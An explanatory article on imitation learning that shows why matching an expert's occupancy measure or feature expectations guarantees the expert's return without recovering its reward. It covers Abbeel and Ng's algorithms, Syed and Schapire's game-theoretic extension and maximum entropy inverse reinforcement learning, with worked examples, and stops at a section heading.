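# Matching an expert's visited states in imitation learning, and why it need not recover the expert's reward

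## What does it mean to match the states an expert visits?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task from recorded demonstrations. Engineers use it when the behaviour they want is easier to demonstrate than to program. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) names ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, as one of the earliest successes. ALVINN used a neural network to map images to driving actions. The network had one hidden layer of five units, which is tiny by present standards, but the system drove across North America.

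The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Someone has to specify that reward first, which can be hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward for driving would have to give each of these an exact weight, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could supply the weights, although they were competent drivers. They add that the true reward may be easy to name in English (perhaps "personal happiness"), but a program can use it only if it is written as a function of the situation on the road.

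Matching visited states avoids this problem. The agent practises until it spends the same proportion of its time in each state as the demonstrator does. It then scores as well as the demonstrator on a reward that nobody has written down or inferred. A few definitions and a short piece of algebra show why.

### States, policies and rewards

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment (for a car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it), and an *action* $a$ is what the agent does in that state. The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The initial distribution $p_0(s)$ gives the probability that a run begins in $s$. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include any information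 from the past that still affects what happens next.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *expert* is whoever produced the demonstrations, and the *learner* is the agent in training. The expert need not perform well, since Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to do well under some unknown reward function, "without necessarily succeeding".

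A *reward* $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state-action pair, or simply to each state. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. Because the policy and the dynamics may both be random, we compare policies by their expected return, $J(\pi)$.

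*Behavioural cloning* is the most direct way to use demonstrations. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, as ALVINN's designers did. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that this requires no practice in the environment. The method remains common in robotics. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a policy that outputs probabilities learns by raising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, and a policy that outputs a single action learns by regression. The survey warns that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself. A slightly misaligned grasp can put it in a situation that no demonstration contained.

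*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same recordings to look for the reward behind them. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the problem as finding a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An agent can then learn a policy by optimising the inferred reward with reinforcement learning. The inferred reward is not unique, because many rewards fit the same behaviour; Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem underconstrained. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, objected that inferring a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) takes considerable computation and still does not tell the learner how to act, even when the aim is only to imitate. They proposed learning the policy directly, by bringing the learner's visits close to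 the expert's.

### Measuring where a policy spends its time

The object to match is the *occupancy measure*. Let $q_t(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at time $t$ and chooses action $a$ there. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ discounts these probabilities, adds them up over all times and rescales the total:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,q_0(s,a) + \gamma\, q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \dots\right].$$Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as the policy's statistical "footprint".

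The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values of $\rho_\pi$ sum to one. At any one time the probabilities of all the state-action pairs sum to one, so without the factor the discounted total over all times would be $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. *PDM* (2026), a paper on training legged robots by imitation, normalizes discounted visits in the same way to get a probability distribution over states. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a more intuitive interpretation of discounting, in which the run has a random length. If the run continues with probability $\gamma$ after every step and otherwise stops, then $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that its last step is action $a$ in state $s$.

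Summing over actions gives the *state distribution*, $\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state and also sums to one. Researchers use it, or the distribution of transitions between states, when recordings of the expert include states but not actions. *Learning from Observation* (2025) surveys that setting and cautions that matching states alone does not generally ensure that the learner behaves like the expert.

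No policy can spread its visits in an arbitrary way, because it has to get from one state to the next. The state distribution always satisfies

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \rho_\pi(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a').$$

Zhu and colleagues interpret the occupancy measure as obeying a conservation law. Some of the probability at a state comes from runs that start there, and the rest flows in from the states before it. The occupancy measure therefore depends on both the policy and the environment, so a learner generally has to practise, or have a model of the dynamics, to find out its own.

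When there are too many states to list, one can summarise them by *features*: functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng define the *feature expectations* of a policy as the vector

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

The definition of feature expectations used here has no factor $1-\gamma$, so they do not sum to one. A feature that equals 1 in every state has an expectation of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when the discount factor is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99. One can estimate the expert's feature expectations by computing the discounted sum of features for each demonstration and averaging the results. Recordings of the states are enough for this.

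Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, consider one indicator feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 everywhere else. The feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted sums of these features, are the occupancy measure up to a scale factor that depends on convention. Syed and colleagues, like Ho and Ermon, leave out the factor $1-\gamma$ when they define occupancy, so they count expected discounted visits.

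The difference is harmless in a proof but can matter in an application. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) observe that multiplying the unscaled, undiscounted count of visits on a finite trip by the number of travellers gives an expected flow of traffic. The scaled and discounted version is a probability, so it can't be read as a number of cars.

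### Why equal visits give equal returns

The expected reward at time $t$ is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the probability of being there. Discounting and adding over time gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} q_t(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

So long as rewards are bounded, the order of the two sums makes no difference. Doing the sum over time first, with $R(s,a)$ taken outside it, leaves exactly the sum in the definition of the occupancy measure, short of its factor $1-\gamma$. Hence

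$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, with the occupancy measure as the weights, divided by one minus the discount factor.

The right-hand side depends on the policy only through $\rho_\pi$. If learner and expert have the same occupancy measure, the two sums are equal term by term, and the expected returns agree under *every* reward $R$, including one chosen after training. Equal state distributions are enough if the reward depends only on the state, and equal feature expectations are enough if it is a weighted sum of known features, the case Abbeel and Ng use.

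"Every reward" here means every function that assigns a number to each state-action pair, with those numbers added up using the same discount factor that defines the occupancy measure. The identity does not cover a bonus for passing through some state exactly once, because whether a step earns that bonus depends on the rest of the run. Enlarging the state to record the relevant history often makes the identity apply, but the learner then has to match visits to the enlarged states.

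### Two rooms

In a small example, an agent is in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other room. Every run starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.5. The expert moves to B on the first step and never leaves.

The expert is in room A only at time 0, which has weight 1. Scaling by $1-\gamma = 0.5$ gives A a share of 0.5. The expert is in room B at every later time, with weights $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$, so B also gets 0.5. The shares are equal, even though the expert spends one step in A and all the rest in B, because with this discount factor the first step weighs as much as all the later ones combined. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same behaviour would give A a share of 0.1 and B a share of 0.9.

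A policy that changes rooms at every step is in A at times 0, 2, 4 and so on. The weights at those times sum to $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$, so A's scaled share is $\tfrac23$ and B's is $\tfrac13$. The conservation law gives the same answer without an infinite sum. All the flow into A from earlier steps comes from B, so $\rho(A) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\rho(B)$, and since the shares sum to one, $\rho(A) = \tfrac23$.

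Suppose each step in B earns a reward of 1 and each step in A earns 0. By the identity, the expert's return is $0.5 / 0.5 = 1$ and the alternating policy's return is $\tfrac13 / 0.5 = \tfrac23$. Adding up the rewards step by step confirms both figures.

| | Expert | Alternating policy |
|---|---|---|
| State distribution (A, B) | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Feature expectations, one indicator per room (A, B) | 1, 1 | 4/3, 2/3 |
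| Return with reward 0 in A and 1 in B | 1 | 2/3 |
| Return with reward 1 in A and 0 in B | 1 | 4/3 |

The last row reverses the reward, and the alternating policy now earns more than the expert. If room A gives reward $r_A$ and room B gives $r_B$, the expert's return is $r_A + r_B$ and the alternating policy's is $\tfrac43 r_A + \tfrac23 r_B$. Which is higher depends on the two rewards, which the learner does not know. A learner that matches the expert's distribution earns $r_A + r_B$ whatever the rewards are, so it does as well as the expert but no better. If only room A gives a reward, staying there forever would earn twice as much as either of them.

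In practice a match is never exact, and the guarantee weakens gradually. For rewards that depend only on the state and are never larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the identity implies

$$|J(\pi_L) - J(\pi_E)| \le \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_s |\rho_L(s) - \rho_E(s)|,$$

where $L$ stands for the learner and $E$ for the expert. The same reasoning works for state-action pairs, and *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation* (2020) uses a version of it to justify measuring imitation by the distance between occupancy measures. In the two rooms, the alternating policy's shares differ from the expert's by $\tfrac16$ in each room, so with rewards between $-1$ and $1$ its return can differ by at most $\tfrac23$. A reward of 1 in B and $-1$ in A reaches that limit. The divisor $1-\gamma$ deserves attention in longer tasks: at a discount factor of 0.99, the same total mismatch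 could cost fifty times as much.

A policy can earn as much reward as the expert without matching the expert's distribution. If both rooms give a reward of 1, the expert and the alternating policy each earn 2, although their distributions differ. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) emphasizes this point and gives cases in which a learner can easily earn as much reward as the demonstrator but cannot reproduce the demonstrator's distribution from any number of samples. Matching is therefore sufficient for doing as well as the expert, but it is sometimes more demanding than necessary. It is attractive because a learner can pursue it without knowing the reward.

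The expert's reward remains unknown even after training. If a learner splits its visits evenly between the two rooms, as the expert does, it must earn the same reward as the expert. But an observer still cannot tell whether the expert left A because B is good or because A is bad. Similarly, Tran and colleagues argue that a model can reproduce the routes travellers take today without capturing their preferences, so its predictions about a new toll or a closed road may not be credible.

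## Why does matching average features guarantee the expert's performance?

Equal feature expectations give equal returns if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Abbeel and Ng built their method on that assumption:

$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s) = w^*_1 \phi_1(s) + \dots + w^*_k \phi_k(s).$$

Every feature takes values between 0 and 1. The weights $w^*$ are unknown, but their absolute values sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between $-1$ and $1$. An engineer has to choose the features but not their weights.

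The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature may be any function of the state, however complicated. If every state-action pair has its own feature, every reward is a weighted sum of features. But with more features, the learner may need more demonstrations.

### The proof

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights come outside the expectation, and the return of a policy is $J(\pi) = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of feature expectations. Suppose the learner's vector lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Then for any admissible weights $w$,

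$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi_L) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi_L) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

The first step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second step holds because a vector whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most 1 has length at most 1.

The guarantee does not require knowing $w^*$, because the inequality holds for every admissible $w$. The expert need not be good either. If the averages in $\mu(\pi_E)$ come from a terrible driver, the learner will drive about as badly. The proof also does not use an inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms produce reward weights along the way, but the guarantee would hold even if those weights were wrong. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make the same point in their textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

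In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) tightened the inequality. The reward that makes the gap in return largest puts all its weight on the feature with the largest mismatch, so the gap cannot exceed that mismatch. If two features are each off by 0.3, the distance between the feature vectors is 0.42, but the return can differ by at most 0.3. They add that this bound limits the gap from the best possible return only if the demonstrator was optimal.

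### Two ways to find a matching policy

Reinforcement learning can find a good policy for a given reward, but here there is no reward to give it. Abbeel and Ng's solution was to make up a series of rewards, each chosen to expose a difference between the expert and the policies found so far. Their *max-margin* algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest possible margin $t$.
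3. If $t \le \epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the expert under any given admissible reward. Which policy that is depends on the unknown reward, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person look through the policies and choose.

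Alternatively, one can combine these policies into a *mixture*, which draws one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are therefore the average of its component policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy. With the probabilities that bring this average as close as possible to the expert's vector, the mixture lies within $\epsilon$ of that vector, and the proof applies to it directly. With $k$ features, a mixture never needs more than $k+1$ policies.

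The *projection* algorithm computes the weights without a support vector machine. It keeps a running point $\bar\mu$, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. In each round, it sets the weights to $w = \mu(\pi_E) - \bar\mu$, the vector from the running point to the expert's feature expectations. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights. The running point moves to the place closest to the expert's feature expectations on the line between its old position and the new policy's feature expectations. The algorithm stops once the length of $w$ is at most $\epsilon$.

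In 2019 Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised this as a case of Frank and Wolfe's 1956 optimisation method. The feature expectations of all possible mixtures of policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. With 4 actions and 100 states there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, too many to list. But the method only needs to find the corner farthest in a given direction, and reinforcement learning does this when the reward weights point in that direction.

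### The two rooms again

In the two-room example, the expert moves from A to B and stays there, with feature expectations $(1, 1)$. Suppose the true weights are 0 for A and 1 for B. The projection algorithm can start from the policy that stays in A forever, whose feature expectations are $(2, 0)$. The first weights are then $(1,1) - (2,0) = (-1, 1)$, which penalise A and reward B. The best policy for these weights moves to B at once and stays there, so its feature expectations are $(1, 1)$ and match the expert's exactly after one round.

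The weights $-1$ and $1$ differ from the true ones, but they equal twice the true reward minus one, and neither doubling the reward nor subtracting a constant changes which policies are better. Now suppose the true reward were 1 in A and 0 in B, so that the expert was making a mistake. The demonstrations are the same, so the algorithm produces the same weights and the same policy. The weights now rank the rooms backwards, but the learner still earns exactly what the expert earns.

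The algorithm needs a mixture if the expert changes rooms at every step, which gives feature expectations $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$. Starting again from the policy that stays in A, the first weights are $(-\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, and the best policy is again to move to B and stay. Neither policy matches the expert, but the expert's feature expectations lie on the line between theirs, two thirds of the way from $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The algorithm therefore stops with a mixture that stays in A with probability $\tfrac13$ and moves to B for good with probability $\tfrac23$. Although neither policy in the mixture alternates between rooms, the mixture has the same expected return as the expert for any rewards assigned to the two rooms.

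By then the weights have shrunk to zero, so we can't use them to infer what the expert wanted, though this doesn't matter for imitation. Gammelli and colleagues warn that max-margin weights can vanish this way when the expert is suboptimal, and recommend a different method for recovering an informative reward.

A mixture can be awkward to use, since an agent that draws a poor policy must follow it for the whole run. Syed and colleagues showed how to turn any mixture into a single policy with the same expected return. The single policy chooses actions in each state in proportion to the weighted average of the components' occupancy measures. In the example, the policy that stays in A makes two discounted visits to "stay in A", which contribute $2 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$ to the average. The other makes one visit to "leave A", which contributes $1 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac23$. The combined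 policy therefore leaves A with probability one half at each step, and never leaves B. Its discounted time in A is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$, the same as the mixture's. Other policies match the same averages (maximum-entropy methods pick the most random one), and the guarantee holds for all of them.

### How many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng proved that both algorithms stop after at most

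$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm. They also gave a variant that can take probability away from poor policies found early on; its number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, at a rate that depends on the shape of the solid.

A second theorem deals with the fact that the learner has only an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, averaged over $m$ demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by no more than $\epsilon$, provided that

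$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded quantities differs greatly from its expected value. Abbeel and Ng apply it to every feature, allowing half of $\epsilon$ for sampling error and half for the error from stopping the algorithm early. The resulting formula includes neither the number of states nor the complexity of the expert's policy.

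However, the formula can require a very large number of demonstrations. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 (returns can range from $-10$ to $10$) and a failure probability of 0.05, it gives $2000 \times \ln 400$, or about 12,000. With only 4 features and the same failure probability, but a discount factor of 0.95 and an error of 0.1, it gives 1.6 million. Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration in their driving experiment.

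These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, so they have to cover every admissible reward, including, as Brown and Niekum point out, rewards that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concentrated on likely rewards instead. In a 5 by 5 gridworld with four features, their upper bound on the learner's shortfall came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. Their approach requires an extra assumption, that the demonstrator chooses better actions with higher probability. Abbeel and Ng's theorem doesn't require this, so it holds even for a demonstrator who is consistently wrong.

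### What the experiments found

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, each with its own feature. About one region in ten had a positive reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction, and the expert followed the optimal policy. The learner came close to the expert's return after a few demonstrations, and after even fewer when the algorithm was told which regions had rewards. A learner that copied the expert's action in states it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations.

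That comparison favoured the feature-matching learner in two ways. The learner had access to the grid's dynamics, so it could solve the grid exactly for any reward. It was also scored on the best policy on its list, which a user who did not know the reward could not have identified with certainty.

The driving experiment was closer to a real use. The simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two other drivers kept to the right, one leaving the road to avoid cars and the other returning to the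 road to hit them. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars.

The table below shows some of the averages, scaled so that each lane figure is the share of time spent in that lane. Each cell lists the expert's figure first, then the learner's.

| Style | Collisions | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
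| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

The learner reproduced all five styles recognisably, including the dangerous ones. The match was loosest for the nasty driver. If only time in the middle lane were rewarded, the learner imitating that driver would have received about 0.15 less per step than the expert. Abbeel and Ng could not report returns because nobody had specified a true reward. They chose each policy by inspection after 30 rounds.

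The weights behind the chosen policies mostly make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee anything about them. The weight on collisions was $-0.077$ for the nice driver and $+0.234$ for the nasty one. For the driver who ignored other cars, it was only 0.009, compared with 0.813 for the middle lane.

### When a feature is missing

The guarantee depends on the choice of features. Suppose the only feature is a car's position, recorded as $-1$, $0$ or $1$ for the left, middle and right lanes. The expert always drives in the middle lane, so its average position is 0. A learner that spends half its time in the left lane and half in the right has the same average. If the true reward is minus the squared distance from the middle, the expert gets 0 at every step and the learner gets $-1$. With a discount factor of 0.9, their returns are 0 and $-10$.

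The projection algorithm can produce this learner. Suppose we ignore the time it takes to change lanes and start from the policy that stays on the left. The first weight is positive, so the best response is to stay on the right. An even mixture of the two policies matches the expert's average, so the algorithm stops. One indicator feature for each lane, as in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, would have prevented this failure.

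Abbeel and Ng also considered rewards that the features capture only approximately. If $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s) + e(s)$, the learner may do worse than the expert by an additional amount proportional to the largest value of $|e(s)|$. Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, gives a similar but explicit term for its own algorithm, which is twice the largest error divided by $1-\gamma$. The lane example shows that the loss can be that large. The best approximation to the true reward is a constant, $-\tfrac12$, which is wrong by $\tfrac12$ in every lane. Twice that error, divided by $1-\gamma = 0.1$, is 10, which is the learner's entire loss. An error in the features is therefore tolerable only if it is small compared with $1-\gamma$.

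In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied learners that lack some of the expert's features. In one of their examples, five cells in a row have rewards of $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ and $1$, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The expert heads right and then alternates between the two best cells. A learner that heads left and alternates between the two worst cells matches the expert's average for the one feature it can observe.

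A teacher who knows what the learner cannot observe can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy, one that alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. The only other deterministic policy with the same average alternates between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, so the learner cannot end up at the far left. Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the *teaching risk*, which is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner cannot detect through its features, when the whole vector has length 1. If the learner matches perfectly everything it can observe, its loss is at most the teaching risk times the distance between its full vector of feature expectations and the teacher's. In the five-cell example, the teaching risk is 1, its maximum.

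A learner can also construct its own features. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) train the features and the policy together. Their reward weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's, much as in the projection algorithm. Given a single demonstration without actions, their method scored 16% higher than its competitors on average over a set of simulated control tasks. But they acknowledge that without privileged information, there is generally no way to ensure that the features can express the expert's reward.

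### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire objected that matching limits the learner to the expert's level, a serious drawback when the expert is poor. They observed that engineers often know whether a feature is good or bad, even if they can't say how good or bad. Collisions are bad, for instance. Reversing the sign of each bad feature makes more of every feature better, so the unknown weights are all positive or zero.

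Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy or mixture $\psi$, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst in comparison with the expert:

$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_{w} \left[w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)\right],$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The value $v^*$ is never negative, because the learner could always do what the expert does. If it is positive, some policy beats the expert on every feature, and therefore under every reward the opponent could choose.

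The alternating expert in the two rooms is easy to beat in this way if the engineer assumes that time in A is bad and time in B is good. Moving to B and staying there reduces the discounted time in A from $\tfrac43$ to 1 and raises the time in B from $\tfrac23$ to 1. The learner gains $\tfrac13$ on both features, so $v^* = \tfrac13$. But if the engineer is wrong and only time in A is rewarded, the learner earns 1 and the expert $\tfrac43$. Syed and Schapire advise anyone unsure whether a feature is good or bad to include both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired with its negative, $v^*$ falls to zero and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

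Their algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then reduces the weights most on the features where the new policy does well compared with the expert, so the next round focuses more on the features where it lags. After the last round, it returns an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$, compared with $k \log k$ in Abbeel and Ng's theorem.

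In a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road, one expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection algorithm reproduced those figures exactly. Syed and Schapire's algorithm learned from the same demonstrations to drive at medium speed without hitting a car or leaving the road. It also drove at medium speed without accidents when it had no expert, so its safe driving came from the signs of the features, not the demonstrations. Another expert, who drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, hit 1.1 cars per second. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at the same speed and hit 0.5 per second.

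Syed and colleagues later replaced the repeated rounds with a single linear program, an idea Abbeel and Ng had raised in their conclusion. The unknowns are the discounted visits $x(s,a)$ to each state-action pair and a margin $B$. The program maximizes $B$ while requiring that the visits obey the conservation law and that the learner's average on every feature exceed the expert's by at least $B$. For every state $s$ the agent reaches, the policy's probability of choosing action $a$ is $x(s,a)$ divided by the total discounted visits to $s$.

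On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's return, while the fastest version of the round-by-round algorithm took 1,128 seconds. But with imperfect experts, the slower algorithm gave better policies. Syed and colleagues had both methods learn from a driver who cared only about speed, then scored the resulting policies under 10,000 random sets of weights. The expert's average return was 8.25, the linear program's 8.84 and the round-by-round algorithm's 9.83. Both methods have the same guarantee, but when several policies beat the expert, the linear program does not reliably choose the best one.

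## How is matching related to inverse reinforcement learning?

Many policies can match the same averages. In the two-room example, the expert who changes rooms at every step spends $\tfrac43$ discounted steps in A and $\tfrac23$ in B. A learner gets the same totals if it leaves A with probability $p$ and leaves B with probability $2p-1$, for any $p$ from $\tfrac12$ to 1. At $p=1$ it alternates like the expert. At $p=\tfrac12$ it leaves A half the time and never leaves B.

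The demonstrations do not determine the reward either. If every state has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward fits any demonstration. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out both ambiguities and proposed dealing with them by choosing the most random way of behaving that matches the expert's averages. This rule selects a single way of behaving, and the calculation that finds it also produces a reward.

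### Choosing the most random behaviour

The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. It is zero when one option is certain, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for a fair coin toss, and largest when all options are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what one knows, because any other choice would mean favoring some options without evidence.

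Ziebart and colleagues applied this principle to whole paths through an environment. The standard way to maximise something under constraints is to use *Lagrange multipliers*, which turn each constraint into a price. Give feature $i$ a price $w_i$, and maximise

$$H + w \cdot \left(\mu_L - \mu_E\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\mu_L$ and $\mu_E$ are the learner's and expert's feature expectations. If the learner has too little of a feature, its price goes up, and if it has too much, the price goes down. At the right prices, the behaviour that maximises the expression matches the expert's averages without any constraint. Since $\mu_E$ is fixed and $w \cdot \mu_L$ is the learner's expected return for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$, the prices are also reward weights.

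The maximisation is short. Let $x_i$ be the total reward along path $i$ at the current prices. We need probabilities that sum to one and maximise $\sum_i p_i\,(x_i - \log p_i)$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one path to another can't improve the total, so the derivative $x_i - \log p_i - 1$ must be the same for every path. Hence $\log p_i$ equals $x_i$ minus a constant, and

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

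This formula is the *softmax*. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, or about 2.7.

The same formula shows how to adjust the prices. The log probability of a demonstrated path is $x_i - \log \sum_j e^{x_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $w_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ on that path, minus the average amount under the model. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the gradient

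$$\mu_E - \mu_L.$$

Following this gradient makes the demonstrations more probable, and the weights stop changing exactly when the averages match. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so one can't list them all. The 2008 algorithm instead works backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action, then forwards to find the expected visits to each state.

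### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the road network around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them. They used GPS data covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They discarded about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The 22 features of a path were the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

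Given the start and destination of a trip, each model had to predict the route. One competitor, maximum margin planning, chooses weights under which the demonstrated routes score better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Another, the action-based model, applies a softmax separately at each junction, using the cost of the best route that follows each turn. As a result, equally good routes can get different probabilities when they branch unevenly. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first turn, the action-based model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives all three the same probability.

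| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model did best on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant, but it beat the best competitor by only about one percentage point of distance. Its lead in probability was larger. Its average log probability was 1.06 higher than the action-based model's, so it gave a typical route almost three times the probability. To speed up computation, the model considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes. The weights implied, for example, a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every extra road segment.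 The experiment measured only how well the weights predicted the drivers' routes, so it could not test whether the drivers really had this preference.

### When outcomes are random

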